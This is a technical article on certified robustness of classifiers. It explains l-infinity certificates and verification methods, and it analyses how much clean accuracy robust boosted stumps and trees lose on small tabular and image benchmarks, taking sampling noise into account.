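# How much accuracy certified classifiers lose: robustness and standard accuracy on small tabular and image benchmarks

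## What a certificate proves and how the loss of accuracy is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. If a classifier learned from data, someone who knows the model can often change the predicted class by altering the input so slightly that a person would see no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A certified classifier comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no alteration up to a stated size changes the predicted class.

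Models trained or chosen so that their robustness can be proved tend to make more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered data. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still calls this loss of accuracy significant for neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training is typically half that of standard training. On smaller tasks, such as tables with eight or ten columns and greyscale images of digits and clothes, the loss is often only a few percentage points, so the choice of comparison model or the size of the test set can determine whether there seems to be a loss at all.

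### The certificate

Let the input x be a list of numbers, called features. Epsilon (ε) is the largest change to an input that the certificate covers. The usual way to measure the change is the l-infinity norm, which looks only at the feature that moves furthest. The l-infinity ball around x is then

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i }.

An adversarial change alters one or more of an input's features, possibly all at once, each by up to ε, and makes the model give the wrong class. A certificate is a proof that no such change exists for that input.

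The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The model classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive, and the input is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball around it is positive.

Exact verification determines the sign of that smallest margin. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this by rewriting a neural network as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. Each unit in the network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A unit needs no variable if the sign of its input cannot change within the ball. The solver searches only over the variables for the remaining units, but in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of units.

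Bound-based verification is faster. It computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input is robust; if it is negative, the input may or may not be robust. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use a simple bound for boosted trees, which are ensembles that add up the outputs of many small trees. They take the worst output of each tree separately and add those up.

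This bound can fail to certify a robust input, as a made-up example shows. One feature has the value 0.5, and ε is 0.2. Tree A contributes +2 to the margin if the feature is below 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Tree B contributes +2 if the feature is above 0.4 and −1 otherwise. The feature cannot be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so the trees cannot both contribute −1. The true smallest margin is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and the input is robust. But the bound is the sum of each tree's separate minimum, −1 + −1 = −2, which is too low to certify the input.

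### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly, and clean error is the rest. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular program has searched for adversarial changes. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within ε alters the prediction. Robust error is the share that the model misclassifies or that a change within ε can make it misclassify.

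Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because no attack can succeed on an example that is proven robust. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the ball around each input includes the input itself, so an example the model already gets wrong also counts as an error under attack. Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that the true robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error, lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

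Tjeng and colleagues measured all of these for one network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1. Clean accuracy was 98.11%, and accuracy under a strong attack was 95.89%. Exact verification put the true robust accuracy at 95.62%, so the attack had missed some adversarial changes. An earlier bound-based method had certified only 94.18%.

Those gaps are small, but others can be far larger. For another of their networks, Tjeng and colleagues let the solver run for up to 20 minutes per image. It certified 69.19% of the images and found adversarial changes for 14.36%. The remaining sixth stayed undecided, because exact verification with a time limit leaves cases open, as a bound does. In a starker example from Maleki and Adibi, one verifier certified 22% of inputs for a digit network. Running a less computationally demanding verifier first, then the original one,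 raised the figure to 36% for the same network. At most 48% of the inputs could have been robust. Certified accuracies from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the verifiers match, whereas the clean accuracy of a finished model does not depend on the verifier.

### The clean-accuracy loss

The clean-accuracy loss is the clean accuracy of the standard model minus that of the robust model, in percentage points. The standard model is one of the same type, trained without regard to robustness. Suppose ten test points give these counts:

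| Test points, out of ten | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 9 | 8 |
| Still correct after an attack | 2 | 7 |
| Correct with a proof | 1 | 6 |

The standard model has a clean accuracy of 90%, an accuracy under attack of 20% and a certified accuracy of 10%. For the robust model, the figures are 80%, 70% and 60%. The robust model therefore loses 10 points of clean accuracy and gains 50 points of certified accuracy. Both the attack and the proof failed on one test example for the robust model, so its robust error is either 30% or 40%.

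If a stronger model of another type gets all ten points right, the robust model loses 20 percentage points measured against it. The 10-point loss is the right measure for someone already committed to this type of model, and the 20-point loss is right for someone who would otherwise have used the best classifier available. Andriushchenko and Hein report results for both comparisons on the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s. They use boosted decision stumps, which are trees with one split that compares one feature with one threshold. Standard boosted stumps had a clean error of 1.7%, and robust stumps trained on the exact worst case had 3.0%, a loss of 1.3 percentage points. Standard boosted trees with up to four levels of splits had an error of 0.4%, so the same robust stumps lose 2.6 percentage points against them, twice as much.

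### What epsilon means on scaled data

How large an ε of 0.3 is depends on the scale of the features. Researchers usually rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, so ε is a fraction of that feature's range.

A perturbation of ε = 0.3 is less demanding on MNIST than it sounds, because most pixels are pure black or white. The dataset has 70,000 images of single digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yadav and Bottou's *Cold Case* (2019) describes how its makers built it from digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The source images were pure black and white, and shrinking them introduced the greys. In an average image, over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A black pixel at 0 that moves by 0.3 is still below 0.5, so rounding every pixel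 to the nearer of 0 and 1 undoes the change. The same paper tried this on an ordinary network with no robust training, and an attack at ε = 0.3 raised its error to at most 11.4%. This doesn't prove anything about other attacks, but it suggests how much of the robustness on MNIST comes from the data.

Rounding also exposes a problem with large values of ε. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a model that thresholds its inputs withstands changes of up to roughly 0.5 per pixel. Some of those changes make the image look like a different digit to a person, but the model still returns the original class, so its answer counts as robust even though it is wrong.

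Medical measurements have no such gap in the middle. If fasting blood glucose in a dataset runs from 60 to 260 milligrams per decilitre, an ε of 0.3 covers a change of 60. A healthy reading of 90 may become 150, well past the usual diagnostic threshold for diabetes of 126, and every other measurement in the row may move by 30% of its range at the same time. A classifier that must give one answer across that whole ball can hardly use glucose at all. An ε of 0.05 allows a change of 10, which is closer to measurement error. Rescaling also lets one extreme patient stretch the range, which enlarges the change that the same ε permits for everybody else. Andriushchenko and Hein used 0.3 on a breast-cancer table, 0.05 on a diabetes table and 0.025 on a table of RNA sequences. They lowered the last two from the values in earlier work to keep clean error acceptable.

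*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) offers a replacement for the digits in the same format, with 70,000 greyscale images of fashion products in ten categories and the same split into training and test images. A common ε for this dataset is 0.1. Researchers who work with two-class models also make smaller tasks from both datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein use the digits 1 against 5 (2,027 test images), the digits 2 against 6 (1,990) and sandals against sneakers (2,000).

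### How much of a difference could be chance

The tabular test sets in the same paper range from 137 examples for breast cancer to 271,617 for the RNA table, and the diabetes set has 154. On the breast cancer set, one misclassified patient adds 0.7 percentage points to the error rate.

If a model misclassifies a share p of n independent test examples, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and two standard errors either way give roughly a 95% interval. Yadav and Bottou work this out for the full digit test set, where an error rate of 1% on 10,000 images comes with an uncertainty of ±0.2 points. For the difference between two error rates, treated as independent measurements, the variances add:

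standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

The table applies the formula to a three-point loss between two fairly accurate models and to the same loss between two weak ones. All entries are in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Test examples | Clean errors of 5% and 8% | Clean errors of 25% and 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.8 (±5.7) | 5.1 (±10.2) |
| 2,000 | 0.78 (±1.6) | 1.4 (±2.8) |
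| 250,000 | 0.07 (±0.14) | 0.12 (±0.25) |

With 150 test examples, chance alone could easily produce a three-point loss. With 2,000, the same loss is clearly more than chance for the accurate pair and borderline for the weak pair. With 250,000, even a half-point loss is beyond doubt. The formula accounts only for which examples happened to land in the test set, not for the variation that retraining the models on a different random split would add.

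The formula also often overstates the uncertainty, because researchers normally test both models on the same examples. Most examples are easy for both models or hard for both, so only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Let a be the number of examples that only the first model gets wrong and b the number that only the second gets wrong. The difference in error is (a − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(a + b)/n. In an example from Yadav and Bottou, two classifiers make 200 and 170 mistakes on 10,000 digits, with a = 40 and b = 10, so the difference is 0.3 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.19 points, which is too large to conclude that the second classifier is better, but the paired formula gives 0.07 points, which is small enough.

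Pairing two models' results example by example reduces the standard error less when the models disagree often. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) contrasts a classifier that does better than another on 2% of the test data and equally well on the rest with one that does better on 30% and worse on 28%. The net gain is two points in both cases, but on 10,000 examples its standard error is 0.14 points in the first and 0.76 in the second.

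Calculating a and b requires the result for every example, which a table of error rates does not contain. The error rates do, however, limit the possible range of the paired standard error. With clean errors of 5% and 8% on 150 examples, it must lie between about 1.4 points, if the robust model repeats every mistake of the standard one and adds its own, and 2.9 points, if the two share no mistakes. Even at the lower value, the three-point loss is only just distinguishable from zero.

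### Training for robustness and selecting for it

There are two ways to get a robust model, and experiments often mix them. The first is to change the training. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) anywhere in the ball, but computing that exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at the worst point an attack can find, which may understate the true worst case. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, taken from a bound-based verifier. This also pushes the model towards shapes for which the bound is tight, and De Palma describes networks trained only on such bounds as easy to verify but subpar on clean data.

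The other way is selection. Any training method yields many candidates, depending on settings such as the number of trees or the weight that training puts on robustness, and someone has to pick one. Three candidates from the same method might have clean and certified accuracies of 97% and 60%, 96% and 85%, and 92% and 88%. If the standard model has a clean accuracy of 98%, picking the third candidate for its certified accuracy gives a loss of 6 points. Picking the second gives up 3 points of certified accuracy but cuts the loss to 2. All three lie on the Pareto front, because none is at least as good as another on both measures and better on one. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to the habit of publishing one such point per method. When they searched for whole fronts, they often found settings that beat the published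 ones on both accuracies.

Selection can also be used without robust training, by training only ordinary models and keeping the one with the highest certified accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein do both. They train against the worst case or a bound on it, then choose the number of trees by robust error on a random fifth of the training data. For the breast-cancer dataset, that fifth is about 109 patients, so one patient changes the robust error by almost one percentage point.

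## Boosted stumps and trees on eight tabular and image tasks

In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein trained the same kinds of robust boosted ensembles on three tabular datasets and five pairs of image classes, so their results can be used to compare the loss of clean accuracy across datasets. Boosted ensembles are a common choice for tabular data.

### Boosting and the exact check for stumps

Boosting adds up many weak classifiers to get a strong one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, an ensemble of T stumps or trees gives an input the score

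F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)

and predicts the class that matches the sign of the score. The margin is then yF(x). Training adds one member per round and leaves the earlier ones as they are. Each new member should reduce the exponential loss, exp(−yF(x)), summed over the training examples. Because exp(−y(F + f)) equals exp(−yF) times exp(−yf), each example enters the next round with the weight exp(−yF(x)), and the examples with the lowest margins count most.

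With stumps, the worst change within the l-infinity ball is easy to find, because each feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do and each stump depends on a single feature. The smallest margin is therefore a sum over the features k:

smallest margin = Σₖ ( lowest total of y·f over the stumps on feature k, with x′ₖ within ε of xₖ ).

The total for one feature changes only at the thresholds, so checking one value in each interval that the perturbation can reach is enough. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the computation, and the time per input grows only as T log T.

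A made-up ensemble of three stumps is small enough to certify by hand.

| Stump | Feature | Threshold | Output below | Output at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The input has the values 0.5 and 0.7 and belongs to class +1. Its score is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7, so the ensemble classifies it correctly. With ε = 0.15, feature 1 can lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. Stumps A and B together give −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 when feature 1 is below 0.45, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 from 0.45 up to 0.60, and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from 0.60 on. Feature 2 can fall only to 0.55, so stump C stays at +0.4. The smallest possible margin is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, which is positive, so the input is provably robust.

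The faster bound adds up each stump's separate minimum. This gives −0.6 − 0.4 + 0.4 = −0.6, so it cannot certify the input. The bound would be exact if every stump used a different feature.

The same sums give the smallest change that can flip the prediction. The smallest margin can drop only when ε is large enough to cross another threshold, and the three thresholds are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 away from the input. Crossing A's threshold lowers the smallest margin to 0.3, and being able to cross B's as well does not lower it further. Once feature 2 can fall below 0.50, stump C gives −0.5 and the smallest margin becomes −0.6, so the certificate holds only up to ε = 0.2.

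Trees are harder because a tree of depth 4 can test four different features on the way to one leaf, so the sum no longer splits up by feature. The minimum for a single tree is still easy to find by taking the lowest output among the leaves that inputs in the ball can reach. Finding the exact minimum for an ensemble is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long. Andriushchenko and Hein used the sum of the individual trees' minima during training and model selection. They also ran a solver on the finished trees to find the exact robust error.

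### Training against the worst case

Robust boosting evaluates a new stump by the smallest margin in the ball around each training example, whereas ordinary boosting uses the margin at the example itself. The method computes this smallest margin exactly for stumps and bounds it for trees.

When a new stump's output is higher above its threshold than below, the worst change pushes positive examples below the threshold and negative ones above it. This is possible for any example within ε of the threshold, so training treats all of these examples as if they were on the wrong side. Suppose a threshold of 0.40 misclassifies 5 of 100 examples and has another 30 within ε, for 35 errors in the worst case. A threshold of 0.55 misclassifies 9 and has only 4 others within ε, for 13. A method that counts worst-case errors picks 0.55, which misclassifies four more examples on the unaltered data. The actual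 method weighs examples by the exponential loss, but it also favors thresholds with few examples nearby and loses any clean accuracy that more crowded thresholds offered.

To find the best stump, the algorithm tries thresholds just outside x − ε and x + ε for every training value x of every feature. For a fixed threshold, the worst-case loss is a convex function of the two outputs, so a simple search finds its minimum. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, the algorithm takes the middle one. It grows a tree by repeating this step at each node, sending examples near a split down both branches. It then prunes the tree until the bound on the training loss is lower than before the round. The time per round grows with the square of the number of training examples, n, whereas for XGBoost, a widely used program for ordinary boosting, it grows roughly as n log n.

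### Clean and robust error on the eight tasks

The breast-cancer table has 10 features, and the diabetes and RNA (cod-rna) tables have 8 each. The image tasks include two pairs of digits, one pair of shoes, and two pairs of traffic signs (speed limit 100 versus roadworks, and speed limit 30 versus speed limit 70).

Errors below are percentages of the test set. Each cell lists the standard model first and the robust model second. The trees have depth 4, and the robust stumps were trained on the exact worst case.

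| Task | ε | Test examples | Trees: clean error | Trees: robust error | Stumps: clean error | Stumps: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 137 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 81.0 → 6.6 | 2.9 → 5.1 | 98.5 → 10.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 154 | 22.7 → 27.3 | 55.2 → 35.7 | 24.7 → 27.3 | 54.5 → 31.8 |
| RNA | 0.025 | 271,617 | 3.4 → 6.9 | 41.6 → 21.3 | 4.7 → 11.2 | 42.8 → 22.6 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 2,027 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 90.7 → 1.3 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 85.4 → 3.6 |
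| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 1,990 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 89.6 → 3.8 | 1.7 → 3.0 | 99.9 → 9.2 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1.7 → 3.6 | 99.8 → 8.0 | 2.4 → 5.7 | 100 → 10.8 |
| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 1,380 | 0.9 → 2.6 | 6.0 → 4.7 | 1.1 → 2.0 | 9.9 → 6.7 |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 930 | 14.2 → 13.8 | 31.4 → 20.9 | 11.3 → 12.9 | 53.7 → 27.6 |

(For the standard trees on the RNA table, the paper's main results list 37.6. A fuller table in its appendix has 37.6 as the error under an attack and 41.6 as the exact robust error.)

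The gain in robustness is usually far larger than the loss of clean accuracy. On the breast-cancer table, a change within ε could make the standard trees misclassify four out of five patients. The robust trees reduce this to about one in fifteen, with no more errors on unaltered data. But on the 100 and roadworks signs, the robust trees lose 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lower the robust error by only 1.3 points. The standard trees were already fairly robust there because ε is only about 0.03.

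Trees lose less accuracy than stumps on six of the eight tasks. On the RNA task, the loss is 3.5 points with trees and 6.5 with stumps. Part of the loss therefore comes from training a very simple model to be both accurate and robust.

### Which losses exceed sampling noise

Here are the same clean-accuracy losses in percentage points, plus or minus two standard errors calculated with the unpaired formula. A negative loss means the robust model was more accurate.

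| Task | Trees | Stumps |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.0 (±2.1) | 2.2 (±4.7) |
| Diabetes | 4.5 (±9.9) | 2.6 (±10.0) |
| RNA | 3.5 (±0.1) | 6.5 (±0.1) |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.1 (±0.2) | 0.2 (±0.5) |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 (±0.5) | 1.3 (±1.0) |
| Sandals and sneakers | 1.9 (±1.0) | 3.3 (±1.2) |
| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 1.7 (±1.0) | 0.9 (±0.9) |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | −0.4 (±3.2) | 1.6 (±3.0) |

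For trees, the loss in accuracy is clearly too large to be due to chance on the RNA table, the shoes, and the 100 and roadworks signs. For stumps, it is clearly too large on the RNA table, the shoes, and the digits 2 and 6, and borderline on the 100 and roadworks signs. The RNA result is certainly not due to chance, since the robust trees misclassify about 9,500 more test examples than the standard ones.

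The largest loss for trees is on the diabetes table, and it is also the least certain. The standard trees misclassify 35 of the 154 patients, and the robust trees misclassify 42. Comparing the two models' predictions patient by patient could reduce the uncertainty, but the paper doesn't report them. The difference of seven patients would reach two standard errors only if the robust trees correctly classified at most two of the 35 patients that the standard trees got wrong. The models differ enough that the robust trees probably corrected more than two, so the experiment doesn't establish whether robust trees lose any accuracy on this table.

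For the digits 1 and 5, the standard trees get two or three images wrong and the robust trees four or five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with a paired test. For the digits 2 and 6, the gap is about six images, which would be distinguishable from chance only if the robust trees repeated nearly all the standard trees' mistakes.

Results also vary with model settings. For the 100 and roadworks signs, whether robust trees are more or less accurate than standard ones depends on tree depth. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained trees of depths 2 and 8, and the robust trees had lower clean error at both. At depth 2, the error is 5.1% for the standard trees and 3.8% for the robust ones. At depth 8, it is 8.7% and 6.0%, a difference of 2.7 points, which is also more than chance. Depth 4 gives the lowest clean error for both kinds of tree, and at that depth the robust trees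 lose 1.7 points.

The loss on the RNA table hardly changes with depth, at 3.3 points for depth 2, 3.5 for depth 4 and 3.4 for depth 8. On the shoe task it is 2.8, 1.9 and 1.5 points at the same depths. These two results are the most reliable of the eight. The diabetes loss is between 4 and 6 points at all three depths, but all three figures come from the same 154 patients, so the repetition adds little evidence.

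### How epsilon and the training method affect the tables

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used an ε of 0.2 on both the diabetes and RNA datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein reduced it to 0.05 for diabetes and 0.025 for RNA. They chose the smaller values to keep clean error acceptable, so the 3.5-point loss on the RNA dataset reflects that choice.

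At 0.2, Chen and colleagues found a larger loss of 8.5 points on the RNA table. Their robust ensemble had an accuracy of 0.880, compared with 0.965 for the standard model, which they call "natural". On the diabetes table, the robust ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 0.786 compared with 0.773, but the difference amounts to only two patients.

Despite the 8.5-point loss, the robust ensemble did not gain a certificate at 0.2. Chen and colleagues' method also judges each split by its worst case, but computing that case exactly means deciding which side of the threshold to put every training example within ε of it. They try only four arrangements: leaving these examples where they are, moving them all to the right, moving them all to the left, or swapping the two sides. They use the arrangement with the lowest score. Another arrangement may be worse, so the result is neither the exact worst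 case nor a guaranteed bound on it. For each example the finished ensembles classified correctly, they used an exact solver to find the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. On the RNA table, the average was 0.034 for the natural ensemble and 0.054 for the robust one, far below the 0.2 used in training. For the digits 2 and 6, with an ε of 0.3, robust training raised the average from 0.064 to 0.315.

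These distances may explain why the RNA table is difficult. An ordinary boosted ensemble classifies over 96% of the table's examples correctly, but the typical example lies so close to the decision boundary that even an ε of 0.025 covers much of the distance.

Chen and colleagues tested more datasets, and the robust ensemble lost accuracy mainly on the non-image ones. It was less accurate on all six of the larger non-image datasets, by between 0.9 points on a set of web-spam pages and 8.5 points on the RNA table. The loss was 3.0 points on a table of forest types at ε = 0.2, and 5.1 points on a table of simulated particle collisions at ε = 0.05. The smallest of these six test sets has 10,000 examples, so chance cannot explain the losses. On the three image tasks (all ten digits, the digits 2 and 6, and Fashion-MNIST), the loss was at most 0.1 points. The comparison slightly favours the robust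 models, because Chen and colleagues gave some of them deeper trees to bring their accuracy close to that of the natural model.

The difference between images and tables is not consistent across the two training methods, since Andriushchenko and Hein found a clear loss on the shoes. They also ran the older method themselves, at their own smaller values of ε and with trees of depth 4. On the RNA table, it had a clean error of 10.2% and a robust error of 24.2%, both worse than the 6.9% and 21.3% for their own method. The choice of method alone therefore changes the loss there from 6.8 points to 3.5. On the diabetes table, the older method had a clean error of 22.1%, one patient fewer than the standard trees, and a robust error of 40.3%. Andriushchenko and Hein's trees misclassify eight more unaltered patients than the older method's but withstand the worst change on seven more. Whether that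 is a good exchange depends on how likely such changes are, and neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

They also tried ordinary adversarial training, in which half of each round's examples come from an attack. It gave a higher robust error than their own trees on all eight tasks, and a higher clean error on five. For the digits 2 and 6, it had a clean error of 2.3% and a robust error of 15.1%, compared with 0.7% and 3.8% for their trees. This is likely because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, boosting never revises its early trees, so the adversarial examples from later rounds affect only the later trees, and the weak early ones remain in the ensemble.

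The effect of ε on clean error is easiest to see when the method is fixed. Andriushchenko and Hein trained robust trees at a series of values of ε on three tasks and plotted the clean error. On the diabetes and RNA tables, accuracy fell as ε grew. On the shoe images, robust training slightly lowered the clean error over a range of ε, but at ε = 0.1, the value used in the main results, it was well above that of the standard trees. Robust training with a small ε can thus reduce overfitting.

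### What happens to the splits

Trees have the advantage that their thresholds can be read directly. Andriushchenko and Hein counted where the splits fall for the digits 2 and 6, and found that standard trees mostly split at pixel values very close to 0 or 1. These splits separate pure black from almost black, or pure white from almost white, so a tiny change to the pixel moves the image to the other side of the split.

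Nearly all the splits of the robust trees lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of up to 0.3 cannot push a pure black or white pixel across the threshold. These splits also reduce accuracy little on unaltered digits, because moving a threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 changes the branch taken only for the few grey pixels in between. The small loss of 0.3 points on this task is therefore plausible given the data alone. On a table with values spread over the whole range, the same move would send many examples down the other branch.

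The robust breast-cancer trees also have no splits near the ends of the range, and none above 0.7. A higher threshold would be of little use, because a perturbation could still push the largest possible value below it.

### A single stump for diabetes

On the diabetes dataset, selecting models by robust error reduced the ensemble of robust stumps to a single stump, which classifies patients by whether one measurement is above a threshold. Training could run for up to 300 rounds, but robust error on the held-out fifth of the training data, about 123 patients, was lowest after the first round.

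The stump misclassifies 42 of the 154 test patients. Its robust error is 49 patients, because it classifies another seven correctly but their measurements are within 0.05 of the threshold. This small gap explains why a single stump does well under this rule. A second stump may correct some patients, but it also adds a threshold that the adversary can push patients across. The choice is based on 123 patients, so one or two of them can change it.

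More stumps would not necessarily have made the results worse. In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues' method ended with three stumps and made fewer errors, both on unaltered patients (36) and in the worst case (47). Stopping after one round may well have caused some of the clean-accuracy loss on this table. The breast-cancer ensemble also stopped early, at two stumps, whereas the one for the digits 1 and 5 has 274.

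### Ten digits and ten kinds of clothing

To handle ten classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train ten ensembles, each of which separates one class from the other nine, and predict the class with the highest score. To certify an image of a 3, they take the difference between the score for 3 and the score for each other digit, and compute a lower bound on each difference. All nine bounds must be positive. They use much deeper trees than before, up to 30 levels, and add copies of the training images shifted by one pixel.

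| Dataset | ε | Clean error | Exact robust error | Robust error by the tree-by-tree bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.2 | 23.2 | 25.9 |

A solver took 5.5 days to compute the exact robust error on MNIST, while the bound took 4.6 seconds. In the two-class tasks, the bound was within half a percentage point of the exact figure for robust trees. On MNIST, which has ten classes, the gap was about three points, so the choice of verifier matters more. The best provably robust neural network in the paper's comparison had a clean error of 1.66% on MNIST and a robust error of at most 8.05%.

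The paper reports no standard boosted trees for the ten-class tasks, so it does not directly measure the loss in accuracy. However, Andriushchenko and Hein report that their non-robust models performed about as well as XGBoost, and Chen and colleagues give XGBoost's accuracy as 98.0% on MNIST and 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Compared with those figures, the robust trees lose about 0.7 percentage points on MNIST and 4.5 on Fashion-MNIST. Both losses exceed sampling noise, since each test set has 10,000 images, but they are rough estimates because the depth and number of trees differ between the papers. The Fashion-MNIST estimate is less reliable because Chen and colleagues reported an error of 9.7% for their robust ensemble, while Andriushchenko and Hein measured 14.4% when they evaluated the ensemble that Chen and colleagues had supplied.

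### Robust boosting since 2019

The later methods mainly improve speed. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, keep the bound that treats each tree separately, but choose splits by counting worst-case mistakes instead of minimising the exponential loss. The count can be updated quickly from one threshold to the next, which reduces the time per round from n² to n log n. In practice, their method was about ten times faster.

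Guo and colleagues compared the new method with the boosting of Andriushchenko and Hein on 18 two-class datasets. The new method's worst-case accuracy was significantly higher on nine, lower on two and indistinguishable on seven. Three of the nine are pairs of CIFAR-10 classes on which the older method did not finish within 12 hours. The paper gives no clean accuracies, so it does not show whether the new method also loses less clean accuracy.

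Guo and colleagues repeated each experiment 25 times with different divisions into training and test data, which shows how much results on small tables vary. For the older method on the diabetes table, worst-case accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across these runs. The clean-accuracy loss of 4.5 points on the same table comes from a single division.

Another approach restricts the structure of the ensemble to make exact verification easier. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes large-spread boosted ensembles, which can be checked exactly against l-infinity changes in polynomial time. An extension of LightGBM, another boosting program, trains them. Checking them was up to a hundred times faster than checking ordinary boosted ensembles with existing verifiers.

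In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) independently tested the 2019 methods on six tabular datasets and reported both clean and certified accuracy. They used an exact verifier and chose ε for each dataset so that worst-case changes would make a standard random forest (an ensemble of separately trained trees that vote) misclassify about a tenth of the examples it otherwise gets right. The table gives median clean accuracy, then median certified accuracy, in per cent. The last column is Andriushchenko and Hein's method.

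| Dataset | ε | Standard boosted trees | Standard random forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 93, 84 | 97, 86 | 94, 83 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 85, 80 | 92, 83 | 92, 90 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 69, 66 | 73, 70 | 73, 72 |
| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 81, 81 | 85, 84 | 85, 85 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 56, 45 | 58, 41 | 60, 60 |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 76, 3 | 77, 10 | 78, 78 |

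Robust boosting has a higher clean accuracy than standard boosting on all six tables, by one to seven points. However, the standard boosted trees are a weak baseline, since they are also less accurate than the random forests on every table. The tuning may be partly responsible, because Gerlach and colleagues chose the settings of every model, including the standard ones, for clean and certified accuracy together rather than for clean accuracy alone. Robust boosting is less accurate than the random forests only on the wine table, where the three-point difference corresponds to about one test example.

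The values of ε are also very small, especially for payment fraud, where a change of 0.015% of each feature's range is enough to ruin the standard models. When ε is this small, robustness may require little more than moving thresholds away from values where many examples cluster. Gerlach and colleagues also suggest that a model can look robust by usually predicting the most common class, and they suspect that some standard boosted trees do this on the fraud table. Robust boosting has identical clean and certified accuracy on the malware and fraud tables, which would fit this explanation but does not prove it.

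The loss of clean accuracy can also be small without a certificate. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that an XGBoost classifier for cybersecurity data lost only 0.1 points of clean accuracy after retraining on examples from an attack that searches at random for harmful changes. The retrained classifier's accuracy under that attack was still only 32% at ε = 0.167 and 7% at ε = 0.3, and its certified accuracy at those ε values can be no higher.

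## Single decision trees on tabular datasets

A single decision tree is usually less accurate than a boosted ensemble, but a person can read it, and its robustness is easy to verify exactly. Results for single trees therefore don't have the gap between the robustness bound and the true robustness that complicates results for ensembles.

### Checking every leaf

Each split on the way to a leaf limits one feature, so a leaf covers a box in input space. The l-infinity ball around an input is also a box, and two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap on every feature. Certifying an input therefore only requires listing the leaves that overlap its ball and checking that they all have the correct label.

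As a step in their bound for ensembles, Andriushchenko and Hein walk down each tree from the root to find every leaf that a perturbed input can reach. At a split on feature j with threshold b, the walk goes left if xⱼ − ε is below b, right if xⱼ + ε is above b, and both ways if both are true. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so a tree of depth 4 needs at most 16 checks. Papers on single trees call the resulting score adversarial accuracy, but it is the same as certified accuracy because the check covers every reachable leaf.

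*Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) illustrates how perturbations cause errors with three examples and one split. The examples are A = (0.2, 0.2), B = (0.5, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.3), and each feature can change by up to ε = 0.2. A belongs to one class, and B and C belong to the other. On the first feature, A can move between 0.0 and 0.4, B between 0.3 and 0.7, and C between 0.6 and 1.0. With a threshold of 0.4, A always lands in the left leaf and C always lands in the right one, so both are robust. B can reach both leaves, and the left one has the wrong label, so B counts as an error.

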